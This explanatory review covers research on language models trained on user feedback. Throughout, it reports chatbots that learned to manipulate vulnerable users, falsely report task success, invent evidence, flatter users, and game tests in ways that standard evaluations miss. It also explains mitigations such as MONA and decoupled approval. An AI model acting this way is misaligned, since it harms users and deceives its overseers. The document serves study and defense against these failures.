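Companies that train chatbots have usually paid people to compare answers. User ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are free and reflect what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from these ratings. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to avoid harmful answers.

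A second language model played the users and rated each reply from their point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 6 would give a reward of 7.4. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely. The researchers repeated the cycle with the new model until its ratings stopped rising.

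They built four kinds of conversation, in which simulated users often rewarded bad behavior:

| Conversation | What raised the ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To report a false success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
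| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Llama produced varied replies through ordinary random sampling, and training amplified whichever ones users rated highly. The researchers found the same pattern in three versions of another model, Gemma-2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

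In the booking conversations, the chatbot exploited what users could not see, as the robot hand did. In the advice conversations, it could earn reward from what users did next. Williams and colleagues scored each conversation as a whole and gave every reply credit for that score, so training reinforced the first reply partly for its effect on later ratings. These conversations lasted only two turns. Harmful behavior did not increase significantly when the researchers tried up to ten, and they attribute this to unstable training. They expect better methods for long conversations to make manipulation more effective, but have not shown this.

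### How the chatbot treated susceptible users

Most people who ask a therapist for help probably don't want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each conversation came with notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while responding appropriately to the vast majority of users.

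The researchers then checked whether the chatbot needed to be told that someone was gullible. In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue. The chatbot still learned to treat the two groups differently, and did so faster than with the original notes. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful. The chatbot could learn to treat users differently from any cue that predicted approval, without understanding vulnerability.

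In another version, both groups opened with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The mix of users affects how much such mistakes lower its reward. Suppose a harmful reply gains one point from a gameable user and loses one from anyone else. If the chatbot is unsure which kind of user it has, the reply gains points on average only when the chance that the user is gameable is above 50%. If the loss is a tenth of a point, that threshold falls to about 9%.

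Cobot also treated people differently, but it had a separate learner for each person, and its users rewarded harmless jokes and games. The therapy chatbot had one policy for everyone and learned for itself which details about a user mattered. Both systems learned to suit each person through the same process, and whether that does harm depends on what people reward.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect by testing. If a chatbot gives harmful replies to only 2% of its users, a test on a random sample of users would find a harm rate of about 2%. Standard tests are even less likely to catch it, because they may not include the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues tried two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user regardless of merit, and one of toxic language. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores did not differ from the original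 model's.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, which it had not done in training. In one example, a man three days off methamphetamine was afraid of losing his job, and the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot encouraged him to take the drug, and its written reasons included the need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. When the notes instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot urged him not to relapse.

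This is weak evidence that the model planned its influence, though it looks that way. The instructions pressed the model very hard to find its deepest motive, and most of its explanations appealed to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues think the model may be constructing justifications for behavior that training had already reinforced. They also cite earlier research in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer.

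### What simulated users can show

The simulation shows that if some users reward harmful replies, ordinary training can teach even an initially well-behaved model what those replies are and whom to give them to. It cannot show how many real people would reward them, because the researchers specified which users were gameable and told the model playing them how to respond. The booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice conversations led to good experiences, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less because the 2% result shows that a small minority of such users is enough. That is a fair reply to the objection that most people are sensible, but it assumes that a chatbot could recognize the real minority as easily as the simulated one.

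Simulated users also don't change in the ways real trainers do. The model playing a user rated replies by the same instructions throughout training, so it could not get bored over a month, become more dependent on the chatbot or learn to distrust it. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than Everitt and colleagues' term, "feedback tampering", because the chatbots mostly exploited weaknesses the users already had, without lastingly changing their preferences.

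They did not run the experiment on real users because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the training caused those replies.

### Wrong answers that people approve

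Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real people as support. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people that it has done the task. They compared each model before and after RLHF on two tasks whose correct answers they knew.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments and did not tell the judges which version of the model had produced an answer.

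None of these evaluators trained the models. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to such questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, they had no large collection of human judgments, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The correlation between this reward and the students' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 among the students themselves.

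| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so RLHF did not simply move the mistakes to harder questions.

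The evaluators took as much care with the RLHF model's answers as with the original model's. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). Their comments and the answers suggest how the RLHF model misled them. In the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, its incorrect programs had more tangled code, so the student evaluators relied on simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

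The programming result follows partly from the choice of reward, because training a model to pass the two easiest tests favors programs that pass easy tests, whether or not they work. The finding still matters because students who write a few simple tests judge programs in much the same way, but it does not show that a model trained on careful human judgments would go wrong as badly. When trained on the true measure of correctness instead, the models improved and misled people much less often.

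The reading result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and attribute much of the effect to major bugs. The code cut the reading passages so short that in about 86–88% of examples the model lacked the information needed to answer correctly. A model without that information can still earn more reward by becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and made small corrections, the misleading behavior disappeared, though the model learned little that was useful. After they fixed the remaining bugs, RLHF appeared to improve correctness greatly.

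Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward, and call their evidence incomplete. They have not overturned the programming result, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But their correction suggests that training may teach a model to answer correctly instead when correct answers can earn approval. It also weakens the case for applying the simulation to real people, since Williams and colleagues had cited the experiment to show that people are open to similar effects. Carroll co-wrote both the simulation paper and the critique.

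### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The release was complete by Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

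In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the handling of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

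Giving users' ratings more weight can make training favor flattery, even if each signal's scores stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. If they make up half, the honest reply scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70.

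This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. The company does not report comparing versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed. Neither post gives the rate of flattering replies before or after the update, and OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releases at the time.

User approval also affected the decision to release the new model. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company decided to release it because of the positive signals from users. Krueger and colleagues had shown that selecting among trained systems can favor influence even when the training itself does not. When a company trains on users' approval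 and then uses that approval to choose what to release, both steps can favor flattery.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

The GPT-4o test is limited evidence that systems trained on human approval learn to influence the people who judge them. Users compared the new model with the old one, and they may have liked the new one for reasons other than flattery, such as its use of memory. To isolate the effect of flattery, a test would need to give people the same information with and without praise.

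Williams and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sharma and colleagues from 2023, that language models tended to confirm users' beliefs and that human feedback seemed to be part of the reason. Wen and colleagues cite the same work, among others, for the observation that people judging quickly often approve of flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

The preference probably isn't universal. Williams and colleagues expect many people in therapy-like conversations to prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. The preference can also depend on how long someone has used a system. The people who first tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it, but within two days of the full release, OpenAI decided to withdraw it, partly because of usage data and user feedback. One possible reason is that people rate replies one at a time. A user may welcome a compliment on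 one business plan, but learns that it means nothing after getting the same compliment on every plan. The early testers may also have differed from users in general.

These results are evidence of how training on approval can go wrong, but they don't establish how often it does in today's models. Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both used models with at most 27 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI's account covers a single update from 2025.

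### Comparison with the shaping experiments

The reactive Tetris agent played badly when its trainer stopped giving feedback. It is a useful comparison for systems that may learn to influence people, because its programmers wrote the rule that was meant to do so.

| Case | Source of the influence | Learned? | Change in the person | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive Tetris agent | Programmers' rule | No | Possibly more attention | Worse than the greedy agent's |
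| Robot hand | Training on raters' choices | Yes | False perception of a grasp | No real grasp |
| Chatbots with simulated users | Training on simulated ratings | Yes | False belief about bookings; more harmful choices in the advice conversations | Worse, with more harmful replies |
| Answers after RLHF | Training on a model of human judgment | Yes, but disputed for the reading task | False belief that answers were right | Almost unchanged |
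| GPT-4o update | Several training changes, including user ratings | Probably | Approval of flattering replies | Worse in OpenAI's judgment, with no published score |

The Tetris researchers and the designers of the score bar and the leaderboards wanted to hold people's attention. In the newer cases, training did not reward attention. Wen's evaluators gave as much attention to the misleading answers as to the others, and Christiano's raters were paid to look at every pair of clips.

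None of the newer studies shows a person's standard changing, although the dog-rating experiment found that people judge the same step differently depending on the learner's past. Christiano and colleagues left little room for such shifts, because they told raters to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. Their raters also chose between two clips, and a rater who has become stricter will usually still pick the better one. Changing standards can affect thumbs-up ratings more easily, because a user rates a single reply and can become easier or harder to please. It is unknown whether ChatGPT users' standards shifted as they got used to praise, because OpenAI reported nothing about how individuals' ratings changed.

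Most of these cases also lack one half of co-adaptation. Wen and colleagues' evaluators never gave the model feedback it could learn from, and the simulated users followed the same instructions however the chatbot behaved. ChatGPT's users both supplied the reward and were affected by the model, and they could change their minds about it. When they did, the response came from OpenAI, which restored the old version.

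## How can designers keep useful signals without rewarding influence over the trainer?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering model only after releasing it to users. Designers can act earlier by setting up training so that the agent still learns from the trainer's judgment but gains little or nothing by influencing the trainer. Two methods attempt this by controlling which feedback counts toward which action, and researchers have tested both in simulation. Simpler precautions concern what the agent displays, when it asks for help, and how the designer checks the trainer and the finished agent. These take fewer resources, but most have not been tested directly.

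### Short-sighted learning with far-sighted approval

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through behavior the designer does not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls it multi-step when it requires at least two steps. The imaginary agent that worked badly so that its recovery would earn praise fits this description.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent on one step at a time. With a discount factor of 0, the agent gains nothing from an action's effect on later feedback. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted in its behavior, an overseer judges how much each action improves the prospects for the whole task:

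reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Suppose a Tetris agent can clear a line now by burying a hole, or clear nothing and leave a neat gap for a long piece. The first move might earn an immediate reward of 1 and an approval of −2, and the second a reward of 0 and an approval of +2. An agent that maximizes approval chooses the second move without looking ahead, because the overseer has already considered the later consequences when giving approval.

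TAMER uses the same division of labor, with a myopic agent and a trainer who thinks ahead. Knox and Stone adopted it so that agents could learn quickly from people, while Farquhar and colleagues adopt it so that an agent learns only plans that make sense to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also say the overseer should approve an action based on whether it looks likely to help, not on what happened after it. A TAMER trainer, however, watches the game continue, so a key press can reflect how earlier placements turned out.

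### What MONA prevented, and what it cost

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same step-by-step rewards for both. In the first task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing them. The model therefore resembled a learner that sets its trainer's standard. Another model rated the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered.

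Ordinary training credited the tests with the reward that came later, and the model learned to write easy ones. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten of its tests used the same already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted it. The ordinary model earned more reward during training but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve.

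In the second task, a model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the answer marked as correct, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to describe similar finances more negatively for some nationalities and to use that tone in its decision. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

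The third task was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for one version of this task. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

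That agent had an ideal overseer, since the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When they added random errors to the approval, one-step agents failed more often. Agents that planned a few steps ahead regained much of the lost performance, but agents that planned far ahead cheated again.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. The best resulting agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might have raised the success rate or brought back the cheating. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat.

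Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA will miss strategies that are better than they look, because it learns only what the overseer approves of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, and a trainer would probably have punished it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was usually enough.

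MONA also does not prevent influence within a single step, because an agent still gains if one action makes its overseer wrongly expect a good result. The method would not have stopped the robot hand that only appeared to grasp, or a chatbot that flatters its user within one reply. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

Multi-step influence can return if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model in training learned to sway the fixed copy through the tone of its summaries. For interactive shaping, this is a reason to collect the trainer's judgment of an action before the trainer sees its result. Doing so would lose some of the information that live training provides, and these experiments did not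 test that tradeoff. All the approval came from language models or calculations, so the results do not show whether people can supply far-sighted approval consistently while their standards shift.

### Decoupled approval

A myopic agent can still learn to influence feedback that arrives after its action, as with the Tetris agent whose tune put its trainer in a good mood. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address this by separating the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. One step of the procedure goes as follows:

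1. The agent observes its state, and its policy gives each available action a probability.
2. The agent draws one action to carry out. It then makes a second, independent draw from the same probabilities to choose an action to ask about, called the *query*. The two draws sometimes match by chance.
3. The agent carries out the first action, which may change the device that records feedback or, in interactive shaping, the trainer's mood.
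4. The supervisor judges how good the query would have been in the state the agent was in.
5. The agent makes the query more or less likely according to that judgment. The action it carried out gets no credit or blame.

Suppose the trainer thinks placement A is worth 2 and placement B is worth 1, but B comes with a tune that adds 3 to whatever the trainer judges next. Under ordinary approval, A gets 2 and B gets 4, so the agent learns to choose B. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and chooses each placement half the time. When it asks about A, the trainer has just heard the tune in half of the cases, so the feedback is either 5 or 2, averaging 3.5. When it asks about B, the feedback is either 4 or 1, averaging 2.5. A is ahead by 1, which is how much more the trainer values it.

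Uesato and colleagues prove that this works in general if an action's influence adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible query, but they doubt that this condition often holds in reality. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback on themselves more than the feedback on other actions. For example, if hearing flattery makes a trainer like flattery more, the feedback on a flattering query will rise more than the feedback on an honest one.

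Their experiments used a simulated room in which an agent collected apples. The agent's feedback was recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
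| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The myopic approval agents learned much as TAMER agents do, and myopia accounted for most of the improvement. These agents tampered with blocks they came across on the way to the apples but did not go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Penalizing detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed.

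Each result averages only two runs, but tampering rates differed by less than three percentage points between runs for every learner except the ordinary one. The larger limitation is that the supervisor was a program trained on the true rewards, and it answered queries over roughly 100 million steps. A person would also have to imagine the consequences of an action they did not see. In Tetris, an outline of the alternative placement might be enough, but a grasp that a robot never attempted would be much harder to judge.

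Uesato and colleagues add that approval should ideally reflect what the agent would do next under its current policy, so trainers would have to change their approval as the agent improved. They thought people might find this unnatural. The dog-rating experiment suggests that people already adjust their feedback to the learner's past behavior, though not necessarily in the way the mathematics requires.

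Later researchers mostly treated decoupling as part of broader ideas. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes it as an especially pure form of feedback on an agent's steps instead of its results. With feedback on steps, an assistant can still change its users' preferences, but training no longer rewards it for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) presents decoupled approval as a case of a more general framework, in which an agent pursues a goal while ignoring effects that occur through particular routes, such as the trainer's state of mind. Farquhar and colleagues consider decoupled approval similar to their own approach but think it requires stronger assumptions.

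### Choosing what the agent displays

A number on the screen can influence a trainer even if the agent has learned nothing about people. Li and colleagues' uncertainty bar fell whenever the trainer pressed a key, whether or not the feedback was sensible. A designer could screen out such displays in advance by training one agent on random key presses and another only on praise. If the number improves in either case, trainers can improve it without teaching well. Li and colleagues did simulate random feedback, but only after their experiment, so they didn't use it to choose a display.

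The average score of a frozen copy would probably pass this check. It takes longer to produce, because the copy must play several games before the number changes, and it directs trainers toward the designer's idea of success. For example, the museum visitors who wanted Mario to collect mushrooms would have seen the score fall when they taught him best.

The designer should also prevent the trainer's feedback from changing how the agent signals, for example with a fixed rule like the one behind Sophie's glances. With a fixed rule, however, the agent cannot learn which signals people understand, and some of Simon's teachers misread its signals throughout the lesson.

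A recent user study shows why the amount of feedback is a poor test of a display. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared a new interface for judging groups of behaviors with the usual choice between two. People gave 86.7% more preferences with the new interface in the same 21 minutes. It led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions, but chance alone would produce at least seven about one time in six, and the paper does not claim statistical significance. The interface helped people compare behaviors but showed nothing about the agent's learning, so the study does not test the rules proposed here for choosing a display.

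Trainers might be less likely to press keys just to make a bar move if they could see what their feedback had achieved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies how users can tell whether their feedback improved an agent, a question it notes has received less attention than how agents learn from people. Because the study used previously trained agents, it doesn't show how making such assessments would affect the feedback people give during live training.

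### Accepting silence and asking for help

A trainer who has no opinion needs a way to say so without teaching the agent something false. One option is a separate "can't judge" key that leaves the agent's predictions unchanged. Unlike silence, pressing it would also show that the trainer is still watching. The agent should not respond to silence by playing worse, and the display should not reward a guess over an honest "can't judge". The key would reduce the number of training examples, since some people will use it to avoid thinking.

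*Pref-GUIDE* provides indirect evidence that interpreting every signal as a preference harms training. It converts the ratings people gave while watching an agent into comparisons between short clips, and records a tie if two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. Without this rule, agents trained on the comparisons did worse. The trainers did not choose the ties themselves, so the study does not show what happens when a trainer can decline to judge.

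Asking for help only when confidence is low also reduces the demands on the trainer. A TAMER agent could ask for feedback only when its two highest reward predictions are close. However, it would miss confident mistakes. If it predicts +3 for a bad placement and +1 for every alternative, it will never ask about the error. To catch some of these mistakes, a designer could also have the agent request feedback on a few randomly chosen steps.

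The designer should set a fixed rule for when the agent asks for feedback, especially if the agent values future reward. Otherwise the agent might avoid asking about behavior that its trainer would correct, as the agent in Armstrong and colleagues' career example avoided asking either parent.

A sensible rule also accounts for how reliable the trainer currently is. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies a model that passes some decisions to an expert whose accuracy changes over time. Most of the model's advantage came from having learned the pattern of the expert's drift during training, and feedback on whether the expert had been right added little when that pattern stayed the same. This is a reason not to rely on a fixed schedule such as "trainers tire after ten minutes", which might fail with a trainer whose reliability changes differently. In the main experiments, the expert's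 accuracy followed a set curve, so the model's requests could not tire the expert.

Experiments with human trainers have tested only parts of this proposal. Peng and colleagues' virtual dog slowed down when unsure but did not ask questions, and Amir and colleagues' learner asked another program rather than a person. A direct test would have people train one agent that asks when unsure, another that asks equally often but at random moments, and a third that never asks.

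### Re-rating fixed examples

Designers can routinely check whether a trainer's standards have shifted by having the trainer rate the same recorded placements before and after a session. Researchers can use the same method to study these shifts. The recordings should range from terrible to excellent. The program can mix them with new ones partway through training and again at the end, so that the trainer is less likely to remember earlier answers. The agent must not help choose the recordings, because it could then affect the measurement.

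Suppose a trainer's average rating on the Tetris scale from −4 to +4 falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the average for a comparison group that trains no agent falls by 0.3 over the same period. About 0.7 of the trainer's fall then needs another explanation, such as what they saw the agent do. To test whether the agent's progress was responsible, another group could train an agent that appears to learn but follows a fixed script and never improves.

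The pattern of change would suggest how to respond. If all the ratings drop by about the same amount, the trainer has become stricter, and the program could adjust older feedback to match. If only the placements that leave holes drop, the trainer may have discovered that they dislike holes, and the program should give less weight to old praise for those placements. But with two dozen recordings and one trainer, such patterns could easily arise by chance, and every round of ratings interrupts training.

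People's ratings are also noisy, so the designer would need to know how much the ratings vary when nothing has changed. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of clips and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores on the task. Those clips were not identical, so the differences may reflect preferences that the score leaves out. The researchers did not use the set to look for drift.

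*Pref-GUIDE* reports differing ratings of near-identical behavior and attributes them to trainers first rewarding exploration and later expecting the agent to reach the goal. But nobody rated the same clip twice, so these data can't distinguish a change of standard from ordinary inconsistency.

The method limits the effect of drift in a trainer's standard without measuring it. It compares each clip only with others from the same five seconds, assuming the standard hardly changes in that time. Ten ratings give 45 pairwise comparisons, which stay the same if the trainer has become one point stricter about everything.

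The researchers tested this on recorded feedback from real trainers and continued training the agents after the people had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, the comparisons produced better agents in all three games than predicting the ratings directly. With feedback from all 50, the comparisons did slightly worse in one game. Combining the judgments of reward models trained on each person's feedback gave the best results overall. But this averaging can hide an important change of mind, and a tune that accompanies only one of two clips would still affect their comparison.

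### Judging the agent without its trainer

The reward an agent receives can understate or greatly overstate what it has learned. Cobot's average reward fell even as it learned what its keenest users liked. In the apple experiment, researchers who looked only at reward would have chosen the worst agent. The ordinary learner's recorded rewards were roughly 300 times the normal size, but its true score was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for the agent whose feedback could not be altered.

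Testing a frozen copy of the agent without its trainer avoids this, and it is the best established of these precautions. Knox and colleagues did so throughout their Tetris experiments, and *Pref-GUIDE* also scored policies saved at regular intervals. The test games take time, and they need a score that the agent cannot influence, because a robot that has learned to hide dropped cups will also hide them from the tester's camera.

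Wen and colleagues could measure how far approval had moved away from correctness because they already knew the right answers. For advice or conversation, designers usually have no right answers to check against. They can ask people who took no part in the training to judge the results. These judges will not share the trainer's changed standard, but a convincing wrong answer can mislead them too.
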